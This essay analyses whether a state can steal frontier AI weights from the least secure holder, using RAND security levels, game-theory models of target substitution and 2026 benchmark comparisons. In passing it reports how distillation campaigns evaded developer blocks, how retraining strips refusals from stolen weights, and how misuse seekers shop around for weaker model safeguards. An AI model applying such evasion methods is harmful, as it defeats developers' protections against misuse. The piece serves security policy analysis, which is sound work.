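# The weakest-developer argument: can a state get frontier AI weights from whichever holder is least secure?

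## The argument and its premises

The weakest-developer argument holds that a state seeking an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model can steal one from whichever holder has the worst security. Several companies train models of roughly similar ability, and cloud hosts and business partners may keep further copies on their own servers. The state needs only one copy, so a company that spends heavily on protecting its own model mostly shifts the theft to a less secure holder.

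Suppose four neighbours each have a key to the same storeroom. One keeps her key in a safe, and another keeps his under the doormat. A burglar who knows this has no reason to touch the safe, so the storeroom is only as secure as the key under the doormat. The AI case differs in an important way because the companies' models are only similar, as if each key opened a slightly different room.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of general ability at the time. A holder is any organisation with a usable copy of a model, whether it developed the model, hosts it or deploys it for customers. The least secure holder is the one from which a given attacker could take a model with the fewest resources or the best chance of success. Target substitution means switching from a hardened target to an easier one that would give the attacker much the same benefit.

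### What a stolen copy is good for

Stealing a model means stealing a file of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The finished weights make up most of the model. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, estimates that a trillion weights would take up a few terabytes.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why that file is worth so much. Training the model to produce the weights reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the structure into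 which the numbers fit, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

Developers restrain their models partly by monitoring and filtering what customers do, and partly by training the models to refuse certain requests. The filters run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The trained refusals remain in the copy but offer little protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many such limits are in the weights themselves or in closely coupled layers, and that whoever has the weights can retrain them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a stolen model to an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, except that the stolen model might come without any mitigations at all. The thief would also be free of the legal and commercial pressures that push companies to deploy models carefully.

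A state that steals weights is still short of chips and know-how. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, but running a great many at once, or training a successor, takes far more, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Weights are a single digital object, but the insights behind them, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, are spread over source code, documents, experimental systems and people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4's weights would not do much for the Chinese Communist Party without the recipe.

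A stolen copy also stays the same while the developer keeps releasing better models, which roughly limits the copy's value. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. If that lag holds, a stolen copy of the best American model would keep China ahead of its own companies for about six and a half months. A copy of a model three months behind the best would do so for about three and a half. Most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so roughly the same estimates apply to anyone who measures the gain against the open-weight baseline, the best model that anyone can download.

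The sum holds only if the thief cannot use the copy to catch up faster. That condition fails in Aschenbrenner's worst case, where a state steals a model that can do AI research and uses it to develop successor models. Even a state that had been far behind might then close the gap.

### Which attackers, and how much security

The difficulty of stealing weights depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five corresponding security levels.

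| Security level | Attackers that a system at this level can likely thwart |
|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, insiders |
| SL4 | OC4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
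| SL5 | OC5: most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority (RAND claims only that a system "could plausibly" do this) |

RAND built the scale from expert interviews, and the experts agreed least about defending against states. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

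The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for the weakest-developer argument. The leading cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, so a developer at SL3 is exposed to operations those states run routinely. The same state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations against a developer at SL4. The SL3 developer is therefore a much easier target, though neither is safe.

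### The four premises

Written out, the argument needs all of these:

1. Several holders have models of nearly equivalent ability.
2. A state can switch from one holder to another without losing much.
3. At least one of those holders is within the state's reach.
4. A near-frontier copy, one close enough to the best model for the state's purpose, will do.

Near-equivalence has had the most support. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large general-purpose language models, the main area of competition. The number of holders is less clear. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) lists nine companies whose chief executives received identical letters from US senators that April: Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. The senators asked how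 many Chinese nationals at each company have privileged access to weights or "weight-adjacent assets". The list mixes developers with cloud hosts, and being on it does not prove that a company has a frontier model. But the senators evidently saw many possible targets. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they also asked each company whether it could prevent Chinese actors from stealing its models. If the weakest-developer argument is right, strong security at eight of the companies would not keep frontier weights from a state that could steal them from the ninth.

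Whether a state can switch targets easily depends on what it has already invested. Some tools work nearly everywhere. A flaw in widely used software can give access to many companies at once, and RAND observes that a state that has already paid to find the flaw can exploit it again at very low marginal cost. Other investments are tied to one target. RAND says dedicated teams carry out top-priority state operations and tailor their research to each organisation, and an engineer recruited at one company is no use for entering another. Switching is therefore easy before an operation starts and gets harder as it goes on.

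The best public evidence of switching comes from distillation, which Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, defines as prompting a model to produce outputs that can be used to train another model. Distillation differs from weight theft because the distiller doesn't access the weights. A September advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes Chinese companies drawing on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, with software that automatically switched to another route when a developer tried to block them. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a closer parallel from Anthropic's own threat report, in which the Chinese company Zhipu first targeted the cyber capabilities of Fable,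 Anthropic's most advanced model, found its defences harder to break, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

That is target substitution, and it also shows an attacker settling for less than the best. But it gives the argument only limited support, because Zhipu moved between two models of the same developer, and opening fraudulent accounts is far easier than breaking into a data centre. The agencies' advisory also counts against the argument in one respect, because it says that the companies tried to take the best features of each American model. An attacker who wants all of those features loses something whenever one developer improves its security, so the analogy of a storeroom with four keys doesn't fit that attacker.

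The same reasoning appears in work on misuse, where the worry is that a criminal or terrorist will talk a model into helping. The research organisation FAR.AI found in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of getting past safeguards varied greatly between companies, and warned that people who couldn't get help from one model could "shop around" for another. Switching is easy here too, because trying another model costs almost nothing.

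Whether a near-frontier model is good enough depends on what the state wants it for. A state that wants help breaking into foreign networks may accept a model some months old, but one that wants to overtake the leader may need a newer one. Aschenbrenner thinks the difference between a lead of one or two months and a lead of one or two years would matter enormously near the point where AI surpasses people. Anyone who agrees with him should hesitate to treat models a few months apart as equivalent. If a state can accept a less capable model, it has more companies to steal from, but an open-weight model is also more likely to be good enough, which would make theft unnecessary. The argument therefore applies only to purposes that more than one closed model can serve but the best open-weight model cannot.

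### The public record of weight theft

The remaining premise, that at least one holder is within a state's reach, is plausible but has not been publicly demonstrated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers commit to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, while others have made no public security commitments, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. It also says that there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have surfaced between then and October 2026. RAND had counted at least one, arguably two, leading models that leaked irreversibly, but these were Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu, which leaked after their developers had shared them.

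The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Jacob Coxon, who worked on model training at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, puts the chance that Chinese spies are already inside those companies at 90%, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the remarks irresponsible. Coxon's figure is a personal estimate, and the presence of spies would not by itself show that weights had been stolen.

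The distillation campaigns are a small piece of evidence on the other side. Infobae reports that Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, who at their peak sent nearly three million a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. A company that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to do this. That suggests only that the companies lack the weights, since a government could steal a model and keep it from its own industry.

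### Two conclusions that people run together

If the four premises hold, they support the conclusion that one developer hardening its security changes little. They don't establish the stronger claim that theft cannot be prevented. The first conclusion depends on there being several holders, and would no longer follow if only one company had a frontier model or if every holder hardened its security at once. The stronger claim depends on the strength of the attackers, not on the number of holders. If the best spy agencies can get into anything, they can get into a single national laboratory too. Someone who accepts only the first conclusion has reason to want a common set of security requirements for every relevant holder, while someone who accepts the stronger claim has reason to stop paying for defences against top-tier states.

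Coxon comes close to the bigger claim. He said in the same interview that pulling ahead of China gives the American companies no great advantage, because China can take their progress at any time. Brundage coined "security doomer" for people who hold either that no one can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that protection would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He wrote his essay in response to them. He thinks engineers can build systems that let queries and answers through but keep the weights in, because the weights are very large and almost nobody needs direct access to them.

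Brundage makes some of the points behind the weakest-developer argument but never states it. In his view, the companies are closely matched, and one that ramped up security alone would fall behind. Aschenbrenner calls a similar problem a tragedy of the commons, because a 10% slowdown may be bad for one company competing with others even when the country would be better off if all of them accepted it. Both explain why companies underinvest in security, but neither says that a company which did invest would be wasting its money. Aschenbrenner rejects fatalism outright, but he cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China, if it made the theft its top priority, would probably succeed even after a private crash programme, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance down to single digits. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have put versions of the weakest-developer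 argument into their own policies.

Brundage proposes shared research and published designs, which would raise what he calls the "waterline" of the whole sector. His proposal suggests an objection to the smaller conclusion, even if all four premises are true. The argument treats each company's security as independent of the others', but working out how to build a new defence is often the expensive part. A developer that hardens its systems and publishes the design makes the same defence cheaper for the least secure holder, which may then adopt it.

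## A worked model of a state choosing among several holders

How much one developer's security matters depends on what else the state could steal, as this example with invented numbers shows. For each holder, p is the probability that an operation against it gets the state a copy of the weights, and v is the number of months by which its model leads the open-weight baseline. Multiplying p by v gives the operation's average value, so a 50% chance of stealing a model four months ahead is worth two months.

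The state then subtracts k from p × v, where k is the number of months of lead it would give up to avoid the operation's drawbacks. These include the staff it needs, the software flaws it uses up and the diplomatic trouble if somebody discovers it. A state that can mount only one operation picks the holder with the largest value of p × v − k, and attacks nobody if even that value is below zero.

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) uses almost the same rule for a terrorist choosing among buildings or cities. The attacker multiplies each target's value by the chance of success and attacks the target with the highest product, provided that product exceeds an opportunity cost. The attacker gets one attempt, because an attack may use up its resources or lead to its detection.

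### One operation

Take three holders that cost the same to attack, and leave the cost out for the moment.

| Holder | Chance of theft (p) | Months ahead (v) | Expected months (p × v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 6 | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | 5 | 2.0 |
| C | 80% | 5 | 4.0 |

The state attacks C, although A has the best model. If A then spends heavily on security and cuts its chance of theft to 5%, the value of attacking A falls from 1.2 months to 0.3. Attacking C is still worth 4.0 months, so the state still chooses C.

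The result would be the same if B made itself impregnable. But C alone could halve the state's best expected gain, from 4.0 months to 2.0, by cutting its chance of theft from 80% to 40%. Below 40%, the state switches to B, which is target substitution, and any further spending by C doesn't change the state's expected gain. So even in an example that suits the weakest-developer argument well, the argument holds for A and B but not for C.

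The argument also depends on C's model being nearly as good as the others. Suppose C is only one month ahead of the open-weight baseline and its security is as poor as before. The state can now expect to gain 0.8 months from an operation against C and 2.0 from one against B, so it attacks B even though C is still the least secure holder. If B then cuts its chance of theft to 10%, the expected gain from attacking B falls to 0.5 months, and the state's best option is A, at 1.2. B's improvement alone has reduced the state's expected gain by two-fifths.

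That reduction can become complete deterrence if attacking also has downsides for the state. Suppose the downsides of any operation are equivalent to losing 1.5 months. Attacking B was worthwhile for a gain of 2.0 months, but attacking A for a gain of 1.2 is not, so B's hardening prevents the theft. In Bier's account, the downsides can include retaliation, lost foreign aid and giving up the value of attacking someone else. Bier suggests that where there are too many valuable targets to guard, increasing these downsides may work better than hardening the targets one by one.

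Costs can also differ between holders, especially if the state has already paid some of them. Suppose that, with the original three holders, the state already has an engineer in place at A. Continuing there costs nothing more, but starting at B or C would cost three months. After costs, C is now worth 1.0 and B less than zero, so the state attacks A, which is worth 1.2. A's cut to 5% now matters, but only a little, because the state can still start again at C for 1.0.

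The arithmetic simplifies by counting six months of lead as worth exactly six times one month. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, where the stolen model can do AI research, one model might be worth far more than another released shortly before it. At a 20% chance of theft, A's model would have to be worth more than 20 months of lead for the state to prefer A to C. That much value is implausible for an ordinary improvement, but less so if only A's model could automate the research.

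### Several operations

A leading cyber power can make more than one attempt. Suppose the state attacks all three original holders and the outcomes are independent. It gets no model only if every holder withstands the attack, which has a probability of 80% × 60% × 20%, or 9.6%. The state therefore has a 90.4% chance of getting at least one model.

If only A improves its security, cutting its risk of theft to 5%, the state's chance of getting the weights drops to 88.6%. A's 15-point reduction helps only when B and C both withstand the attack, which happens 12% of the time, and 12% of 15 points is 1.8 points. Even perfect security at A would leave the state with an 88% chance. If only C improves, cutting its risk to 20%, the state's chance falls to 61.6%. With all three holders at 20%, it is 48.8%.

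Improving A's security helps much more once B and C have improved theirs. If B and C are already at 20%, cutting A from 20% to 5% lowers the state's chance of getting the weights from 48.8% to 39.2%. This 9.6-point reduction is more than five times what the same measures achieved when C was at 80%.

The chance of getting at least one model also doesn't show which model the state gets. If C's model is only one month ahead, 38.4 of the original 90.4 percentage points are cases in which the state steals only that model. The state's chance of getting A's or B's model is 52%, which falls to 43% if A cuts the chance that its model is stolen to 5%. Developers with clearly better models therefore have more reason to protect them than the 90.4% suggests.

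### Limited capacity, shared flaws and alarms

Three independent and equally well-resourced attacks favour the state about as much as the model allows. The table changes these assumptions one at a time and shows the chance of stealing at least one AI model for a state that chooses its targets to maximise that chance.

| Security | One operation | Two operations | Three operations | Three, with a shared flaw | Three, with an alarm |
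|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 80% | 88% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 85.6% |
| Only A cut to 5% | 80% | 88% | 88.6% | 89.7% | 84.4% |
| Only C cut to 20% | 40% | 52% | 61.6% | 65.4% | 51.4% |
| All three at 20% | 20% | 36% | 48.8% | 53.9% | 35.2% |

A state that can run only one or two operations doesn't attack A, so hardening A has no effect. Limited capacity can also mean that the state spreads the same staff more thinly. If attacking all three holders at once halved the chance of success against each, the state would get at least one set of weights only 56.8% of the time. It would do better to attack only C, where it succeeds 80% of the time. The single-operation model is therefore a reasonable picture of RAND's top-priority operations.

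The shared-flaw column assumes a 10% chance that the state has found a flaw in software that all three holders use, and that the flaw gives it access to all of them. This possibility hardly changes the result while C is at 80%, but it matters a good deal once all three holders are secure. With each at 5%, it raises the state's chance of getting the weights from 14.3% to 22.8%. No holder can remove that extra risk by hardening the rest of its systems.

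Shared weaknesses don't always help the state. Suppose each holder's chance of theft stays the same, but any attack that works on a better-protected holder also works on the worse-protected ones. Attacking A and B as well as C then doesn't improve the state's chance of getting at least one model, which is 80% instead of 90.4%. But its chance of getting all three is 20% instead of 6.4%.

In the alarm column, the state starts with the easiest holder. If that attempt fails, the other holders hear about it and halve the state's chance of stealing from them. The alarm makes little difference at the starting position because the first attempt usually succeeds. With all three holders at 20%, the first attempt usually fails, and the alarm lowers the state's overall chance of success from 48.8% to 35.2%. Alarms and common hardening therefore reinforce each other. But the holders have to notice the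 attempt in time. If the state entered all three before anyone raised the alarm, its chances would be those given for three operations.

Repeated attempts may bring penalties. *Blue versus Red* (Fultz and Grossklags, 2009) models attackers who may suffer penalties as they attack more. At the starting position, the second and third operations add only 10.4 points to the 80% chance that the state gets from C, so a modest penalty might lead it to stop after one. With all three holders at 20%, the extra operations more than double its chance of success. Hardening all three therefore gives the state more reason to keep trying, and each further attempt exposes it to detection.

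### Weakest links and best shots

The defenders' choices matter too. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer asked what happens when a public good, one that benefits everybody whether or not they paid, depends on people's efforts in different ways. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the idea to computer security, using a city's walls as an example. The defence is a total-effort good if it depends on the combined work of all the builders, a weakest-link good if attackers can climb over at the lowest point, and a best-shot good if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

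Keeping near-frontier weights from a state is close to a weakest-link good when the models are equally useful, because the state can target the least secure holder. Inventing a new defence and sharing the design, as Brundage proposes, is closer to a best-shot good, but each holder still has to install the defence, which is again a weakest-link problem.

Varian gives each participant a benefit if the system works and a cost for each unit of effort. Each participant chooses the effort that maximises the probability of success times the benefit, minus the cost. In the weakest-link case, effort above the lowest level adds cost but no protection, so each participant matches the lowest effort among the others, up to the most it would choose for itself.

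Suppose A would be willing to spend $90 million, B $70 million and C $30 million, and a dollar buys the same protection at each. All three spend $30 million. In Varian's terms, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of the whole system. They could spend even less, because if everyone expects the others to spend $10 million, nobody gains by spending more. Varian shows that participants who move in turn and can see what the others did avoid this outcome and reach the highest level that the least willing one will accept. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports laboratory experiments that strongly supported the theory when subjects moved in turn, but showed only partial progress towards the ideal when they chose simultaneously.

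Adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable if their costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include one whose costs are very high. But a total-effort system becomes more reliable as it grows, because it is then more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply.

This differs from the usual account of why companies neglect AI safety, which is free-riding. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, explains that each company pays for its own safety measures while everyone shares the benefits, so each is tempted to rely on the others. A developer can't free-ride when security depends on the weakest link, because nothing A does makes up for poor security at C. If A holds back, it does so because C's poor security has already made A's extra effort useless.

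Varian recommends a standard of due care for weakest-link systems. Anyone who falls short of it pays the others' losses when the system fails, and anyone who meets it pays nothing. Participants also know from the standard what to expect of each other, which helps them settle on the best of the possible levels of care.

Varian also considers a deliberate attacker, with the outcome depending on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's cost is lower relative to what it stands to gain than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to raise its effort to its limit and the attacker keeps attacking. A state that values a frontier model far more than the developer values keeping it secret would be in the stronger position. This would be true even with only one holder, so it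 supports the claim that theft cannot be prevented more than it supports the weakest-developer argument.

### Being harder to rob than one's neighbour

In Varian's model, all participants lose when the system fails. But a company may care much more about protecting its own weights than about whether a state gets somebody else's, which would give it a reason to be slightly more secure than its competitors.

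When the state has only one operation, C can avoid being the target by reducing its chance of theft to just below 40%, because the state then prefers B. B then has a reason to get below C, and the two can keep reducing their chances in turn until both are below 24%. An operation against either is then worth less than 1.2 months, so A becomes the target and joins in. Bier calls this a security race. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang studied a similar "weakest-target" game in *Secure or Insure* (2008), in which players try to stay just above the lowest level of protection. In almost every version they examined, the players put in more effort than would have been best for the group.

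Such spending is partly wasted because it moves the attack to someone else. Bier imagines a technology that makes a building invulnerable but is affordable only for buildings of more than 100 storeys. If terrorists then attacked 99-storey buildings instead, the technology would protect the owners of the tallest buildings but make society hardly any safer. Bier also suggests that security measures at the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express.

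It is less clear that the race is wasteful for AI weights. Bier compares the owners' spending with their losses, but the theft of a dangerous model could harm many people besides its owners. In the example, the race also cuts the state's best option from 4.0 months to 1.2, so it does more than shift the attack between holders. If the public stands to lose much more than the companies do, the companies may stop racing too soon.

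B and C may not race at all. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer can keep selling access to it and may never learn of the theft if the state keeps it secret. C's private loss could then be small, which would give it little reason to outdo B and make Varian's low common level more likely. A has little reason to maintain its security under either account. If A cares about the whole group, C has made A's extra effort useless. If A cares only about itself, it could let its chance of theft rise to almost 67% before the state preferred it to C.

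A single decision-maker would instead spend the money on C first, until an operation there was worth no more to the state than one against B, and then on both until they matched A. B and C would then be at 24% and A at 20%, so the holder with the better model still needs somewhat better security. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, found that a defender does better to allocate resources centrally and to make the allocation public. They also found that the defender may sometimes prefer a site to be more vulnerable, even when reducing the risk there would be free, because too much protection at one site deflects attacks onto a more important one. This can't happen in the example as long as the defender loses exactly what the state gains, because weakening a holder can't reduce the value of the state's best option.

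The number of targets also matters. Bier calculates that when there are very many targets and the defender cannot tell which the attacker prefers, none is worth defending, because each is so unlikely to be attacked. Defence is worthwhile when there are few valuable targets. By that standard, a handful of frontier developers is a manageable number, but each additional copy of the weights at a cloud host or business partner makes it less manageable.

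### Losses that spread

Even a company that secures itself perfectly can suffer from somebody else's failure. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 because of a bag it checked in. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is a further 10% chance of the same loss from a bag transferred from that airline. Screening costs 185 and removes only the 20% risk.

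If the other airline screens, screening costs 185 and not screening costs 200 on average, so it is better to screen. If the other airline doesn't screen, screening costs 185 plus 100 for the transferred bags, or 285. Not screening then costs 200 plus 80, or 280, because the transferred bags matter only in the 80% of cases where the airline's own luggage hasn't already caused the loss. So each airline does better by matching the other's choice. Whenever screening costs between 180 and 200, it is stable for both airlines to screen and also stable for neither to screen.

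For a developer, the equivalent of a transferred bag might be a theft from a competitor. If a state stole C's model and gave it to companies that compete with A, A would lose part of its lead even though its own weights were safe, so protecting those weights would be worth less to A. The 1.8-point benefit from A's hardening follows the same logic, because A's protection helps only when no other holder's security has already failed.

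How the loss spreads makes a large difference. A bomb explodes on one aircraft, but a virus on one computer can infect every other computer on the network. With ten airlines and the same risks, an airline would screen whatever the others did if screening cost less than 180.9. The corresponding figure for ten computers is about 77.5 under Kunreuther and Heal's formula, and it falls towards zero as the network grows. A stolen model is more like the virus, because a state that passes it on can harm every other developer at once.

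This model leaves out target substitution, because neither airline's screening causes the terrorist to attack the other. An airline that screens its luggage makes the other airline safer, whereas a lock that sends a burglar to an unlocked house nearby makes the neighbour worse off. A developer that strengthens its security could push the state towards a competitor, but it could also close a route into a cloud host or supplier that the two companies share. The weakest-developer argument includes only the first effect.

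Where both outcomes are stable, a small intervention may be enough to move the group from one to the other. In the two-airline example, a fine of just over 5 for not screening would make screening worthwhile for each airline, whatever the other did. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could require its members to screen and let them refuse bags from airlines that don't. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to participants who differ from one another and gives conditions under which a change by some leads the rest to follow.

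### The exact conditions

A state with one operation has an expected gain of p × v − k from attacking a given holder. If A hardens, the state's best expected gain can fall only if attacking A had a positive expected gain that was higher than for any other holder. Even then, it can fall only as far as the gain from attacking the next-best target, or to zero if no other attack is worthwhile.

The claim that one developer's hardening changes little is therefore true of every developer only if at least two are nearly tied as the best target. In the original example, C is clearly the best target because it offers twice as much as B. If B's chance of theft had also been 80%, both would have offered 4.0 months, and no developer acting alone could have lowered the state's expected gain.

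If a state attacks every holder independently, hardening A lowers the state's chance of getting the weights by the drop in the chance of theft from A, multiplied by the chance that all the other holders withstand the attack. The weakest-developer argument holds to the extent that this product is small, and it fails once the other holders are reasonably secure.

Applied to a particular developer, A, facing a state with one operation, the argument therefore needs all of these:

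1. Another holder already offers the state at least as much as A does, after costs.
2. That holder's offer does not fall when A hardens.
3. The state knows enough about the holders' security to choose the easier target.
4. One copy is enough, so that a second model would add little to the first.

Small changes to these conditions alter the answer. If A published its new designs and C used them to get from 80% to 60%, the state's best option would fall from 4.0 months to 3.0, although A's hardening alone would not have lowered it. If the state couldn't tell whose security was weak, it might attack A because A has the best model, and A's cut to 5% would then reduce the state's expected gain from 1.2 months to 0.3. If the state attacked all three and wanted something different from each model, so that the prizes added up, the three operations would be worth 7.2 months in total, and A's hardening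 would remove 0.9 of that, or one-eighth.

Outsiders can estimate v from the scores that developers and independent testers publish for the leading models, but they cannot measure p for any real holder, and the companies themselves may not know it.

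## How close the leading developers' models were in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, the best public models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were probably less than three months apart in general ability. That supports the premise that several holders have nearly equivalent models. But the three companies' models differed more on particular tasks than on average. Open-weight models were also not far behind, so a lead of a month or two over a competitor can be a large part of what a thief would gain.

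### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark can't separate the best models once they all score close to 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch can work out how much harder one benchmark is than another when several models have taken both, and these overlaps link all 41.

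The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. A model with ability C, taking a benchmark with difficulty D, has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is the benchmark's steepness, or how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the known results, using a Bayesian method that also shows how uncertain each estimate is. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

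The same gap in ability can look small on one benchmark and large on another. Suppose one model has an ability of 165 and another 167. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, they should score 82% and 85%. On one with a difficulty of 166 and a steepness of 0.3, they should score 43% and 57%. These benchmarks are invented, but real ones also differ in steepness, and Epoch AI publishes a fitted curve for each.

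### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scores 167 on the index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released two days earlier, scores 165. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point gap equals about 1.7 months of progress. Because of rounding alone, the true gap could be anywhere from one to three points, or roughly 0.9 to 2.6 months.

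Neither company is likely to keep such a lead for long. By Epoch's count, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, a state that took six months to prepare a theft would see three or four changes of leader before it was ready. It would have little reason to choose its target by the current ranking, and could instead break into whichever close competitor was easiest to enter and wait there for the next release.

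Waiting would get the state a model as capable as today's best, but other developers' models would have improved by then. A state that wants to stay ahead of everyone else is therefore worse off choosing the second-place developer, while one that only needs a certain level of ability just has to wait a few more weeks.

Both companies released new models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models now hold the top two places on Epoch's index.

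### Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes its own Intelligence Index, which helps to place the other developers. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October. It combines nine evaluations, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. These are version 5 scores for leading models from six developers, as of mid-November:

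| Developer | Model | Score | Can anyone download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | No |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | No |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | Yes |
| Mistral | Large 4 | 26 | Yes |

Anthropic's score comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Mistral's comes from machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's gallery of models. OpenAI's score is the sum of GPT-6 Astra's 57 and the five-point gain reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, at about the same time, and Artificial Analysis (2026) called it a small improvement on Carbon.

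OpenAI gained its five points in about two and a half months, or two points a month. At that pace, OpenAI was a month and a half behind Anthropic in mid-November, and Google was two and a half months behind. This conversion is much rougher than the one for Epoch's index because it relies on a single pair of models. OpenAI's gap looks smaller when measured by dates. Its 62 came only eight days after Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, and before that announcement the best score was Google's 60. Google had held the lead for no more than two weeks, after taking it from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

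Meta and xAI are easier to place using July scores from an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reported scores of 51 for Meta's new model and 54 for xAI's Grok 4.5, against 59 for OpenAI's best model and 60 for Anthropic's. Meta has since released Muse Wonder, which ranked first on one of the nine evaluations when version 5 of the index appeared. Its overall score can't have been above 50, because Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50 and Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places.

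A change of tests can also move models up or down. In early September Artificial Analysis (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied. On version 5, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored at most 55, the third-place score. A difference of two or three points between companies is therefore weak evidence that one is ahead.

Users rank the models differently again. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the votes, put Google's models in the top three places for 16 to 22 November, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. No OpenAI model was in the top ten. IT之家 warns that the votes measure preference, not ability, so they matter less to a state that wants help with hacking or research.

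### Gaps that an average hides

Two models with nearly the same average score can differ substantially on the task a state cares about. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were one point apart on version 5, but Astra scored 72% on a set of research-level physics questions and Opus scored 61%. Opus led on one of the coding tests, 46% to 42%. Five companies each had a model that came top on at least one of the nine evaluations.

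Single tests are also noisy. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Astra 68.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 64.8%. Astra's two scores differ by about 5 points, presumably because the testers set up the runs differently, which is more than the 3.3 points between Astra and Carbon.

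Other gaps are too big to be noise. On RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic's previous model had scored 27.6%, so the gap opened with a single release. The gap may not apply to robotics in general, since the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on Artificial Analysis' robotics test and Fable 5.2 scored 75.

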